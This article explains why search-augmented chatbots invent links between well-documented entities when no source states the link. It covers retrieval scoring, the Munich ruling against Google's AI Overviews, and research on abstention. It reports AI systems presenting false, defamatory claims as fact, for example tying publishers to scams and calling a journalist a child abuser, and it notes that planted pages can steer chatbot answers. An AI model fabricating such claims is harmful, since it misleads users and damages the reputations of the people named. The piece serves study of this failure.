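# Data voids in search-augmented chatbots: when no reliable source links two known entities

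## Chatbots that search, and links that nobody has documented

A search-augmented chatbot retrieves web pages or other documents and uses them to write its answer. ChatGPT, Claude and the AI features of Google Search can all work this way. This works well for questions that some page already answers, such as a date or a price, but less well for questions about how two well-known people, companies or things are related when no reliable page describes the relation. The search then returns plenty about each but nothing about the connection, and the chatbot often makes one up. One such answer, which tied two publishers to scams, led to a court ruling in Munich. The usual term for such an invention is hallucination. Fabrication is a narrower term for stating as fact something that neither the sources nor the model's knowledge supports.

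### From question to cited answer

These systems use a general method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A program retrieves passages from a corpus, the body of documents it can search, and puts them in a language model's input with the question. The model then generates an answer from both. A corpus can be as small as one company's files or as large as the public web. Google describes its AI Overviews, the written summaries that appear above search results, this way in its guide for website owners, and also calls the method grounding.

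Products differ in detail, but they follow much the same steps. A user types a question, and the model either answers it directly or generates a search query. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the documentation for developers who build on Claude, the model generally answers questions about settled facts directly and searches for news, prices and facts about particular people, organisations or products that may have changed. Chatbots usually reword the user's question when they search. In an example from OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, and ChatGPT sends a search provider the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". After the first results return, it may send a narrower query, such as "CHS-114 conference 2025". Google's systems issue several related queries at once, which the company calls query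 fan-out. A question about a lawn full of weeds might become separate searches for herbicides, removal without chemicals and prevention.

The text of the results then goes into the model's input, and the model may generate another query. Anthropic says that finding a single fact typically takes one to three searches, while research that compares things or covers several entities takes ten or more. Finally, the model writes its answer and attaches citations.

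In Anthropic's worked example, the model searches for "claude shannon birth date", receives the Wikipedia article, and writes a sentence giving the date and town of the mathematician's birth. The citation consists of a link and a snippet of at most 150 characters. Even in this easy case, the snippet includes the date but ends before the town, so the reader has to open the article to check the rest. OpenAI more generally advises readers to check cited sources, warning that citations can be incomplete, outdated or wrong.

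### Entities, relations and triples

Shannon's birthday is a fact about one entity, that is, one named person, organisation, place, work or thing. The harder questions involve two. Take an invented pair: Lena Orvick, a designer of glassware, and Brimstad Lamps, a manufacturer. A relation is whatever connects them, and computer scientists write it as a triple:

(Lena Orvick, designed for, Brimstad Lamps)

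A triple consists of a subject, a predicate and an object, in that order. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model*, a technical standard for data on the web, defines asserting a triple as saying that the relationship named by the predicate holds between the subject and the object.

The notation is useful because it shows that a source supports a claim only if it contains both names and the right predicate. A court report that Orvick once sued Brimstad supports a different triple, and a trade-fair programme that lists the two on the same page supports none, or at most the claim that both exhibited there. A question can also contain a triple as a premise. "Which lamps did Orvick design for Brimstad?" has a false premise if she never worked for the firm.

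### Where the idea of a data void comes from

The nearest established concept is the data void. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term. It entered print in May 2018 in *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018), a short report he wrote with danah boyd of Microsoft Research and the institute Data & Society. The report uses it for search terms for which the relevant material is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". These terms lie in the long tail between "basketball", which has more pages than anyone could read, and a random string of letters that returns nothing. The report's example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Bing and Google both reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page held mostly pages that weather, property and directory services generate automatically for every town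 in the country. Anyone with a new website and a little skill at search engine optimisation could have taken over that first page.

The 2018 report sorted voids into three types. Golebiewski and boyd (2019), in *Data Voids*, the fuller version of October 2019, arrived at five:

- Breaking news: searches for a name jump before legitimate coverage exists, and manipulators publish first.
- Strategic new terms: manipulators coin a phrase, build a stock of pages around it and then push it into the mainstream.
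- Outdated terms: writers drop an old phrase long before searchers do, which leaves it open to whoever still publishes under it.
- Fragmented concepts: related ideas acquire separate vocabularies, so that people who search in different words land in different bodies of material.
- Problematic queries: disturbing search terms that have returned bad results in the past go on doing so until someone publishes something better.

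One of their breaking-news cases is similar to the problem discussed here. After a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, people on Twitter and Reddit tried to associate the town and then the gunman with "Antifa". Many people had already heard of Antifa, and Sutherland Springs became widely known within hours, but the manipulators invented the link between them.

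The idea was about search engines because that was where its originators saw the trouble. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), boyd recalled watching, in 2016, conspiracy theorists and supplement sellers capture search terms that few other people used. No search engine at the time told its users that there was too little information on a topic. Engineers had designed them to return something, and when good pages were scarce that meant poor ones. Position mattered as well: on Bing, fewer than 3% of queries led anyone to the second page of results. (Google, boyd added, took up the problem under the name "information gap", so as not to use a Microsoft employee's term.)

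Researchers have since applied the concept to chatbots. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov and colleagues (2025) gave four chatbots 13 prompts based on Kremlin-linked disinformation and collected 416 responses. Of these, 34 referred to a known network of disinformation sites, and almost all of the 34 answered prompts about details too obscure for mainstream coverage. The researchers call their small audit preliminary, but the pattern is what one would expect of a system that answers from whatever search returns.

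### One written answer in place of a list

In a data void, a list of links and a written answer fail differently. Suppose someone types both invented names into an ordinary search engine. The results include interviews and museum catalogues for Orvick, and trade press and a company register for Brimstad, but no entry contains both names. A patient reader can notice that, and any connection between the two is the reader's own inference. A chatbot makes the connection itself. It might write "Orvick designed Brimstad's first glass lamps in 2009", with one link to an interview and another to a history of the firm. Both pages are genuine and about the right entities, but neither supports the claim that Orvick designed the lamps, or the year.

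Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) note in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* that a chatbot's prose also hides cues that are easy to see on a results page, such as an odd mix of blogs and fringe forums with no reputable source among them.

The old results page rarely carried a warning, though. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (Robertson, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media, run in three rounds between October 2023 and September 2024. About 1% drew a warning banner. Nearly all of these banners were the kind Google shows when it finds no particularly good match for the search, which is the kind that best fits a question about an unrecorded relation. The banner for unreliable results appeared on 301 queries in the first round and on none in the last, although the average quality of the results had hardly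 changed.

It is unclear whether such signals reach chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues recommend passing them on and note that little is known about current practice. Anthropic's documentation lists four items for each search result: the address, the title, the date of the last update and the encrypted content. None of these measures how well the results as a whole match the query. A search with no matches does return an empty list, which is an unmistakable signal, but a search for two well-documented names will rarely come back empty.

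Search also affects tone. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) put 11,000 real Google queries to several systems and counted tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps". In answers from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, these made up 2.5% of all words without web search and 1.5% with it, a fall of 40%. The paper's headline figure of 60% comes from comparing GPT-4o-mini without search to Google's AI Overviews, at 1.0%, and so compares different companies' models. Words expressing certainty also became rarer, so the prose became flatter rather than more emphatic. Some of the lost hedging may have been unnecessary, because the queries were everyday ones and most presumably have good answers online. Still, the result suggests that readers can't rely on cautious wording to identify answers with thin support.

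The remaining option is to check the sources, which few people do. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* used the browsing records of 900 American adults from March 2025. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. Summaries appear more often on long queries and questions, so the two groups of searches also differed in other ways. Agarwal and Sen (2026) avoided this problem by using a browser extension to hide AI Overviews from a random subset of more than 1,000 users. They report in ProMarket that when an overview appeared, clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8% and searches that ended without any click rose by 34.5%. Those users still had a list of links under the summary, whereas chatbot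 users have only the citations.

### The undocumented link

An undocumented link is a relation between two well-documented entities that no reliable source in the corpus states, whether or not the relation is real. It is a data void in the sense that reliable material for the query is missing. In the classic cases a term lacks reliable coverage, but here both terms are well covered and only the link between them is undocumented.

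When a chatbot has no reliable source for a link between Orvick and Brimstad, four situations are possible.

| Situation | What is true | What the corpus holds | What search returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No link | Orvick never worked for Brimstad | Nothing that states the link | Pages about each, none about the link |
| Unwritten link | She did, and nobody recorded it | Nothing that states the link | Pages about each, none about the link |
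| Missed link | She did | A reliable page that states it | Pages about each, none about the link |
| Unreliable link | Either | Only unreliable pages that state it | Pages about each, and one or more that assert the link |

A missed link is documented, but the table includes it because the system can't distinguish it from the cases in the two rows above. The page may use Orvick's maiden name, be in Norwegian, or rank too low for the program to fetch it. The unwritten row also includes links recorded only where no search engine reaches, such as in a paper order book in the firm's cellar; boyd counts knowledge that is not in a public, machine-readable form as a separate type of ignorance. Unreliable links pose a different problem because they give the model a page to repeat, and people sometimes plant such pages for that purpose.

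The system can't distinguish the top three rows when search returns the same text for each and the model retained nothing relevant from training. Its answer depends only on the question, the retrieved text and what it retained, so each possible answer has the same probability in all three cases, however carefully the model reads the passages. The retrieved text may well be the same, because the fact that separates the cases is either in Orvick's working life or on a page that search missed. Training sometimes helps, if the training documents included the missed page, and another search may find that page. Neither helps to separate a link that doesn't exist from one that nobody wrote down. That would take negative evidence, such as an interview in which Orvick says she never worked for a lamp maker, and people rarely publish denials of claims that nobody has made.

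Yet the three cases call for different answers. "They have no connection" is correct only if there is no link. "Orvick designed for Brimstad" is correct in the other two cases, but only by luck, and any year or product that the model adds is still a guess. Even if the claim turns out to be true, it is a fabrication, because nothing the system had supported it. The remaining option is abstention, which means withholding a direct answer and saying that the link is unknown or unsupported, or that the question is flawed.

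A question about an unknown or invented entity is easier to catch. Guerra and colleagues open their paper with a parent who asks whether a supplement with the made-up name "Ulvexa" is safe for a child. A search for it would return nothing or a few pages of obscure origin, the model's training text would not contain the name, and the parent has probably never seen it in a shop. The strange name is a warning to the parent and potentially to the software. Orvick and Brimstad, by contrast, are both familiar names. Searches for each return long lists of results from reputable sites, and most of what the chatbot writes about either one will be right, so checking the names one at a time will reveal nothing wrong.

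## The Munich case: two publishers and scams that no source tied to them

In January 2026, Google's AI Overviews associated two well-documented Munich publishers with other companies. The publishers sued, and on 28 May 2026 the Regional Court Munich I (LG München I, 2026; case 26 O 869/26) accepted that they had no connection to those companies and ruled mostly in their favour. The judgment reproduces the overviews and compares them with the pages Google linked to, so readers can trace the false association from the search to the answer.

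### What the overviews claimed

The first publisher, the company behind Verlagshaus24, has twelve imprints and an online shop. The second belongs to the first and publishes mainly books and magazines on technology and history under the name GeraMond. On 20 January someone searched Google for "Verlagshaus24" and "Betrugsmasche", a German word for a scam. The search didn't require any prior suspicion, since Google did not dispute that its autocomplete suggested "Betrugsmasche" when a user typed "Verlagshaus24".

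The query was two words rather than a question, but the overview began with "Yes". According to the text that LG München I reproduces, Verlagshaus24 had a reputation for dubious business practices, especially subscription traps. Two other firms, one of them Medienverlag 24, were named in brackets. The overview then listed features of the alleged scam: customers took out paid subscriptions without realising it, digital content stayed locked after payment, letters went unanswered, and the company traded under different names to make itself hard to identify. Its examples of such names included outside firms and the second publisher. Among other things, it also advised objecting to debt collectors by registered post and consulting a lawyer.

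A second search on 26 January produced a new text with the same mistake in a shorter form: Verlagshaus24, "also known as Medienverlag24". It included a further accusation, that people received bills for business listings or "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that many of them could not remember. As a triple, the central claim was:

(Verlagshaus24, also known as, Medienverlag24)

Wrongly treating two names as one company is especially harmful, because a model that makes this mistake can then apply every complaint about one name to the other without inventing anything else.

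The first source listed in both overviews was a law firm's article titled "Vorsicht vor ...", or "Beware of ..." (the published judgment omits the rest). The article did not mention the publishers. The court, LG München I, found that the accusation about phone calls clearly came from this article. None of the other linked pages connected the publishers with the outside firm or described frequent changes between the names. Even a crude check, such as searching the cited article for "Verlagshaus24", would have revealed the problem.

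The judges did not say why the system confused the companies. The most likely cause is that their names are similar. "Verlagshaus" means publishing house, "Medienverlag" means media publisher, and both names end in 24. The search word may also have contributed, because a query containing "scam" tends to return pages about scams, and the closest match to the publisher's name on such a page was apparently another firm's name. Experiments are better evidence than a court file for how models merge passages about different entities.

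### What a correct answer looked like

The publishers had to contact Google more than once to get the text changed. Their lawyer wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyer to an online form, which the publishers then used. The search still returned a similar overview on 10 February, and Google asked for more information on 24 February.

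Before the judgment, however, the same search began to return overviews with an explicit warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm that appeared "in a similar context". Google attributed the change to a revision through machine learning.

The new overview applied the accusations only to the firm they were about. It also told readers that the two companies are different, which they needed to know because anyone who searches for this publisher and "scam" is likely to come across the other firm. But that claim needs its own support, and the judgment does not record which source, if any, the overview relied on. Company register entries could show that the two are separate companies, but not that they have no dealings with each other. A more cautious overview would have said that the complaints were about the other firm and that no source connected that firm with the publisher.

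### Whose statement was it?

Google's main defence was that it operates a search engine, which automatically displays third-party information. German law distinguishes between someone who causes an infringement directly and someone who contributes to it. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice put search engines in the second group. They can't be expected to vet everything they list, so they normally have to act only once someone has pointed out an obvious violation.

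LG München I held that this rule did not apply to AI Overviews. Google's overviews used its own words and structure, from the opening "Yes" to the advice at the end. Above all, they contained claims that none of the linked pages made. Google could also have checked those claims without contacting anyone, by comparing the overview with the pages behind it. The judges added that people can search the web well without overviews, so the concern that had led the Federal Court of Justice to protect search engines mattered less here.

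The Federal Court of Justice had also ruled on autocomplete in 2013. It held the operator responsible in principle for its own suggestions, but generally only after the operator learned of a possible violation. The Munich judges saw a clear difference between overviews and autocomplete, because a suggested search term is part of a question rather than an answer to it.

They also said that a narrower rule would leave a gap. Someone defamed by a web page can demand that its publisher withdraw the statement. The Munich publishers could not do that, because the statement they objected to first appeared in the overview, not on any of the sites behind it. If Google were liable only for obvious violations, nobody would have to answer for an invented link that can be recognized as false only after a closer look. This argument applies to undocumented links in general, since by definition no reliable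 source states them.

The judges left open whether a duty to check might begin only when someone reports a problem. They did not need to decide, because the publishers had complained both by email and through the form. It therefore remains unclear what Google would owe a company that has not yet noticed the statements about it in an overview.

Google also argued that users can open the links and know not to trust AI output blindly. The court replied that the chance to disprove a statement does not normally release anyone from liability for it. German courts already apply this principle to people who read only the front page of a newspaper, provided the headline makes sense by itself. The overview also made sense by itself, and it contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that if users had to check every link, the overview would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed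 for it.

### Was the link false?

Google said that it did not know whether the publishers were connected to the other firms, and so could not be expected to recognise at first glance that they were not. This is partly fair, since two companies can share an owner without any website reporting it. But the overview had stated that the connection existed instead of leaving the question open.

The publishers submitted a sworn statement that they had no links with the other firms. Google offered nothing specific in reply, and LG München I found no sign of a connection in the documents Google had filed. The court therefore treated the link as untrue for these proceedings. The case was an application for a preliminary injunction, in which a party has to make its case credible rather than prove it fully.

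The judges relied on different evidence for authorship and for falsity. They attributed the claim to Google because it did not appear in the linked pages, and they found it false based on the sworn statement. If the publishers had owned Medienverlag 24, the claim would still have been a fabrication in the sense used here, but Google would probably have won on that point, because German law generally requires companies to tolerate true statements of fact.

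Google's strongest factual argument rested on reviews and forum posts in which people complained about Verlagshaus24's unfulfilled subscriptions, unfriendly service, unjustified payment demands and changing names and web addresses. The court replied that anonymous reviews do not prove that their contents are true, and that review sites do not normally verify them. The reviews also described poor service, not customers who had subscribed without knowing it, and they contained nothing reliable about a connection with the other firms. Google bore the burden of proving accusations this damaging, and it had not shown that it or its AI had checked them in any way.

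These complaints make the case less clear-cut than press summaries suggest. The overview invented the link between the companies, but some of the other claims that the court banned, such as those about locked content, may have come from real customers of the publisher. In those cases, the overview may have presented weak evidence as fact. A system would need different checks for the two errors, because comparing the text with its sources exposes the invented link but may miss a bad summary of a real complaint.

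The court classed the accusation of dubious business practices as an opinion. German law protects even unfounded opinions, but the court banned this one because it rested mainly on the false link. The judges also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than usual because the text was an algorithm's output and did not express anyone's conviction.

### What the court refused, and the appeal

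LG München I banned the claim that suggested fraud, but it refused the publishers' request to ban the claim that they worked with a particular debt-collection agency. It refused because working with a debt collector is not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, and because the publishers' sworn statement did not cover the agency. The court did not find that the claim was true. Many invented links are similarly ordinary, and a company that objects to one may have to provide the evidence against it.

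The court also refused to ban the claim that the publishers sold subscriptions in a dubious way and collected debts. It reasoned that neither overview made this claim and that readers might at most infer it. This is puzzling, because the 20 January overview, as the judgment reproduces it, ends by describing a known scheme in almost exactly those words.

Google has to pay 80% of both the court costs and the publishers' legal fees. Each publisher pays 10% of both the court costs and Google's legal fees. Each breach of the injunction can cost Google up to €250,000. The injunction was still needed even though the overviews had already changed, because Google had not signed a binding undertaking and the algorithm might produce the old claims again.

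Google announced in June that it would appeal, as Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported. The company told The Decoder, in *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*, that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and not the way AI Overviews work in general. One judgment about two overviews can't establish whether that is true, which would take audits of many answers. No appeal decision appears to have been published by early December 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Germany*, an entry in a technology regulation database, lists the injunction as in force.

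Other German courts may take a different approach. Four days after the Munich ruling, LG Berlin II (2026) treated Google's AI texts as a new format for search results rather than as the operator's own content. However, that was a trademark case about imitation perfumes (52 O 62/26 eV), and nobody had complained that the AI texts made a claim missing from their sources.

### Similar errors about people

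The best-known case involving a person is that of Martin Bernklau, a German journalist who had reported for years on trials in and around Tübingen. In 2024 he entered his name and home town into Microsoft's Copilot, a chatbot that searches the web. The broadcaster SWR reported that August that Copilot had described him as a child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a con man who preyed on widows. These descriptions came from the kind of trial he had covered.

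Bernklau did not share a name with any of the defendants, so the error probably arose because his byline appeared above articles about their crimes. A search for his name would have found it in every one of those articles, whereas the article cited in the Munich case did not contain the publishers' name. Bernklau's articles linked him to the trial as its reporter, but the chatbot described him as the defendant. He filed a criminal complaint, but prosecutors in Tübingen declined to pursue it because no person had written the statements. The Munich publishers avoided this obstacle by suing the AI's provider in civil court, where they did not have to show fault.

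Canadian media reported in December 2025 that the Sipekne'katik First Nation had cancelled a concert by Ashley MacIsaac, a well-known fiddler from Nova Scotia, after an AI Overview wrongly described him as a convicted sex offender. The error came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same surname. The First Nation apologised to MacIsaac after the concert date had passed.

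## What search returns when no page states the link, and what repeated searching does

The first source behind the Munich overview was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers. Search systems often return pages like this because they rank pages by how closely their words or topic match the query. A page can match well on both without stating the relation the user asked about.

Some errors arise earlier, when the system doesn't search at all. Most AI platforms use an automated routing step to decide whether a question needs a search. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article from a journalism research centre at Columbia University, reports that companies do not disclose how this step works. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, Wired asked ChatGPT about the capture, and ChatGPT answered that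 it had not happened. Two days after the raid, ChatGPT searched the web for the same question and answered correctly. Questions about two familiar names may carry a similar risk, because the model has retained so much about each that the system may not search.

### How keyword search scores a page

The standard formula for keyword search is BM25 (the letters stand for "best matching"). Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, derive it from a model of how likely a document is to be relevant. The formula gives a document a weight for each word t in the query and adds the weights up:

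score = Σ idf(t) × tf / (tf + k₁ × (1 − b + b × dl / avdl))

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the document, dl is the document's length, and avdl is the average length in the collection. Engineers choose the constants k₁ and b, usually between 1.2 and 2 for k₁ and between 0.5 and 0.8 for b. The factor idf, short for inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight:

idf(t) = log((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

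N is the number of documents in the collection, and n is the number that contain the word. Published versions of the formula differ slightly. For example, Stanford NLP's textbook page *Okapi BM25* uses the simpler log(N/n).

The second part of the formula rises with each occurrence of a word but levels off below 1. With k₁ at 1.5 and a document of average length, one occurrence gives 0.4, two give 0.57 and six give 0.8. A word missing from the document adds nothing to the score but doesn't lower it, so an interview with Orvick that never mentions Brimstad keeps its full score for "Orvick".

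BM25 also ignores word order, so "Orvick sued Brimstad" and "Brimstad sued Orvick" get the same score. Robertson and Zaragoza report that attempts to include word positions have brought only small improvements. They suspect that for many queries, a person could still judge a document's relevance with its words scrambled. That is plausible when the query is about a topic, but scrambling a sentence can destroy the information about who did what to whom.

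As an invented example, suppose a corpus has a million passages, all of average length. "Orvick" occurs in 200 of them, "Brimstad" in 500 and "designed" in 50,000, which gives idf values of 8.51, 7.60 and 2.94 (using natural logarithms). The query is "Orvick designed Brimstad", and k₁ is 1.5.

| Invented passage | "Orvick" | "Brimstad" | "designed" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-fair programme that lists both | 2 | 2 | 0 | 9.21 |
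| Interview with Orvick | 6 | 0 | 3 | 8.77 |
| History of Brimstad | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7.26 |
| Article on another designer's lamps for another firm | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2.26 |

If the system passes the top three passages to the model, the model gets a list with both names, a page about Orvick, and a page about Brimstad. None of them states that she designed anything for the firm. The only passage that describes that kind of relationship ranks last and is about other people.

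Suppose the corpus also contains a passage that states the link in one sentence that uses each of the three words once. It scores 7.62 and comes third, behind the programme and the interview. If it used "created" instead of "designed", it would score 6.45 and drop to fourth, behind the history of the firm. The model would then not receive it, and the result would be a missed link.

Real search engines use many more signals than this. Robertson and Zaragoza describe giving extra weight to titles and to the text of incoming links, and adding features such as a page's age or how many other pages link to it. In their model, these added features don't depend on the query, so they can rank a reputable page about Orvick higher but can't distinguish pages that connect her with Brimstad from pages that don't.

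### Embedding search and the top k

Embedding search would probably find the passage with "created". A neural network converts each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system converts the query in the same way and ranks passages by how close their vectors are to it. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

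similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Since "created" and "designed" mean nearly the same thing here, replacing one with the other should barely change the passage's vector.

The same tolerance lets in near misses, such as the article about another designer and another lamp maker. It ranked low in the keyword search but may now rank high because it makes a very similar statement. Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026) point out in *The Magnitude Mirage* that a search model of this kind can give a high score to a document that fits the general meaning of a query but violates one of its conditions. In a question about a relation, the identities of the two parties are such conditions.

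Both methods return the top k passages, where k is a number such as three or five, though even these may be poor. A keyword search returns nothing only if no document contains any of the query's words. An embedding search always returns passages unless someone sets a minimum similarity, because every passage in the corpus has some similarity to the query. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) write in *Search Engines Never Say No* that "a miss looks exactly like a hit". Commercial systems often re-sort the first results with a second model, but engineers tune that model to rank results well, not to detect when all of them are useless.

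### Why a fixed cut-off does not solve this

Discarding every passage that scores below some threshold would not solve the problem in the invented example. Any threshold low enough to keep the passage that states the link, which scores 7.62, also keeps the programme and the interview, because the passages are all on topic and the score measures little else. LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular toolkits for building RAG systems, offer this kind of filter.

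A given score also means different things for different queries. BM25 scores grow with the number and rarity of the query's words. Robertson and Zaragoza warn that these scores are hard to turn back into probabilities of relevance, because the derivation drops quantities that don't affect the ranking but are needed to calculate a probability.

Holdcroft and colleagues tested thresholds with 11 retrieval methods and 28 datasets and found that they work badly. They counted a search as successful if the top results included at least one relevant document, and used AUROC to measure how well the highest score separated successful searches from failed ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen successful search has a higher top score than a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. With the top 25 results, the better methods reached about 0.75 on ordinary topical queries.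 On queries that require logical reasoning, all the methods scored between 0.52 and 0.61.

The gap between the first score and the last worked better. For one embedding model, it raised the measure from 0.58 to 0.72 on topical queries, although gains on the reasoning queries were mostly below 0.1. The researchers also had a language model answer the reasoning questions from the top five documents, and it got 63.5% right overall. When it answered only the tenth of the questions with the highest top scores, accuracy was only 65.8%, but choosing the tenth by the gap raised it to 74.1%. In *Your Retriever Already Knows*, Veselý, Průšek and Franc (2026) also use the shape of the score list to predict whether the results contain an answer, and found that this method offered the best balance of speed and quality in their tests.

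The gap between the first and third scores probably wouldn't help much with undocumented links. Benchmarks of this kind generally use queries that have a relevant document somewhere in the collection, so a failed search resembles missing a documented link. Two well-known names can also produce many strong matches of similar quality. In the invented example, adding the passage that states the link shrinks the gap from 1.95 to about 1.6. Establishing whether the results are sufficient context, meaning text that supports a plausible answer without outside guesswork, requires reading them.

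### What happens when the system searches again

Further searches can turn up a missed link, because a new query may use the maiden name or verb that the source uses. If nobody has documented the link, each new search only adds more passages about the two entities. At three passages per search, ten searches can give the model thirty passages that are all on topic but never mention the link.

The new queries can also contain a guess. Chandradevan and colleagues noticed that Claude models often searched for an answer they had already guessed. A model whose guess was a lamp from 2009 might search for "Orvick Brimstad 2009" and then get pages that mention 2009.

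*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without search on 1,188 questions, half of which had no answer. Some of the unanswerable questions were about something unknown ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"). Others had a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or were underspecified ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). The researchers matched the unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar meaning and length, to make the two groups hard to tell apart on the surface.

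Nine models answered every question, first without search and then with a tool that searched Wikipedia by embedding similarity. Each search returned three passages of about 100 words, and a model could search up to ten times. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers and agreed with a human annotator on 84 of 100 answers to unanswerable questions.

Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it lowered average abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that drop comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight models fell from 52.7% to 50.2%. Seven of those eight abstained less with search, so search probably does reduce abstention. With 594 unanswerable questions, though, a change of two or three points in a single model could be chance.

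The paper's main claim, that search harms abstention, is therefore true on average but overstated for most of the models. Search helped a great deal with answerable questions and did modest harm on unanswerable ones. The models' poor abstention without search seems at least as important, because they already answered nearly half of the unanswerable questions.

More searching did not help for long. The researchers gave o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, its own search tool and raised the limit in steps from 0 to 19 searches. Abstention fell from 52.3% to 46.3%. Accuracy on answerable questions peaked at about seven searches. Across both kinds of question, accuracy was 57.4% without search, about 59.9% with one search allowed and 60.9% with three, and it never went higher. The cost per correct response, counting a correct abstention as correct, meanwhile grew from 722 tokens to more than 9,000.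 (Tokens are the word fragments that models process. The measure counts a quarter of the input tokens and adds 500 for each search.)

Abstention also varied with the source of the passages. Six of the models abstained on 50.2% of the unanswerable questions with a current copy of Wikipedia, 46.5% with live web search, and 50.1% with a noisy web collection that excluded Wikipedia. The noisy collection may have done better than live search because uniformly poor results make it easier to recognise that a question has no answer. If so, undocumented links are a problem for chatbots, since the open web has plenty of good pages about each entity.

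GPT-4o-mini also became less likely to abstain after a series of answerable questions in the same conversation. People may well ask who Orvick is and what Brimstad makes before asking about an undocumented link between them.

### Negative evidence is rare

Xie and colleagues include an example in which a user asks for the latest coordinates of Atlantis. Without search, Kimi-K2, a Chinese open-weight model, answered that Atlantis has no accepted coordinates because nobody has shown that it existed. After a single search, it gave the latitude and longitude of the Richat Structure, a rock formation in Mauritania, as the most promising location. The search returned speculation about where the city might be, and the model treated it as an answer.

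To find out how much the retrieved text matters, the researchers had a language model label which documents were negative evidence. For an unanswerable question, that means a document indicating that the question can't be answered, for instance by contradicting its premise or describing the matter as uncertain. They then grouped the unanswerable questions by what the searches had returned.

When none of the documents was negative, the six models in this analysis abstained on only 16 to 20% of the questions. When all of them were negative, abstention rose to between 89 and 99%. The mixed cases fell in between, at 36 to 57% where negative documents were in the minority or tied, and 72 to 84% where they were in the majority. (The paper also lists figures running from 0 to 100% for these groups and describes them as shares of queries. They add up to about 200% for each model, so they are almost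 certainly shares of negative evidence.)

The paper describes the remaining documents as positive, meaning they seem to support an answer. But the labelling instructions covered only whether a document gave a reason to abstain, so "positive" appears to include documents that are merely on topic. That makes the result more relevant to undocumented links. Orvick's interviews and Brimstad's company history would both count as positive, although neither supports an answer about the relation.

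Training may also explain some of the difference between the groups. A famous misconception attracts pages that debunk it, and a model has probably seen it debunked in training too, so it might abstain whatever the search returned. But negative documents were scarce for these questions as well, making up 13 to 22% of what the models retrieved. The share is presumably close to zero for an undocumented link.

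### Prompts and added documents

Xie and colleagues tried four ways to make models abstain more often without retraining them. Three changed the instructions. The first told the model that a question might be unanswerable and that it could reply "I don't know". The second added examples of suitable answers, and the third had the model classify the question as answerable or not before trying to answer it. The fourth added ten synthetic documents to the corpus for every question, each explaining why information on the subject was unavailable. The results are averages over six models.

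| Change | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention on unanswerable questions | Tokens per correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Instruction that abstaining is allowed | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Instruction with examples | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Separate check of the question | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
| Synthetic negative documents | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

On average, the instructions raised abstention by 10 to 13 points and lowered accuracy by less than two points, but some accuracy losses were larger. With the simplest instruction, Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, gained 17 points of abstention but lost 5.5 points of accuracy.

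These instructions may help less with undocumented links. In the separate check, the model sees only the question, and the instructions tell it to treat a question as answerable if a search might resolve it. "Which lamps did Orvick design for Brimstad?" fits that description. The second method's examples include the capital of the moon and the US president in 2050, and a model can recognise the problem with both before it searches.

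The synthetic documents added only 3.6 points. The researchers suggest that the search ranked many of them too low, or that the ordinary documents outnumbered them. The method also could not cover relations in general, because a million entities form about 500 billion pairs, most of which have no connection worth writing about.

The larger limitation is that none of the three question types isolates an undocumented link. The researchers avoided questions that fail only because a search misses the answer, to study the model's decision by itself. A question about Orvick and Brimstad can be clear and have a true answer that no source states. The closest type is the false-premise question, which applies if Orvick never worked for the firm. On those questions, search lowered abstention from 69.6% to 60.7%, or from about 68% to 64% when Hermes3-3B is excluded.

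### Questions with a break in the middle

A later test, *HopRefusalBench*, came closer to the problem and used newer models. Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one above, gave ten models 889 unanswerable multi-step questions. In some questions the first step is impossible, in others a middle step or the last. Questions of the middle type begin with a valid step, continue with a connection that fails, and then ask for something that depends on that connection. A similar question would be "In which city is the lamp maker that hired the designer of the Halden vase?" If Orvick designed the vase, a model can find her easily, but nobody has recorded that a lamp maker hired her.

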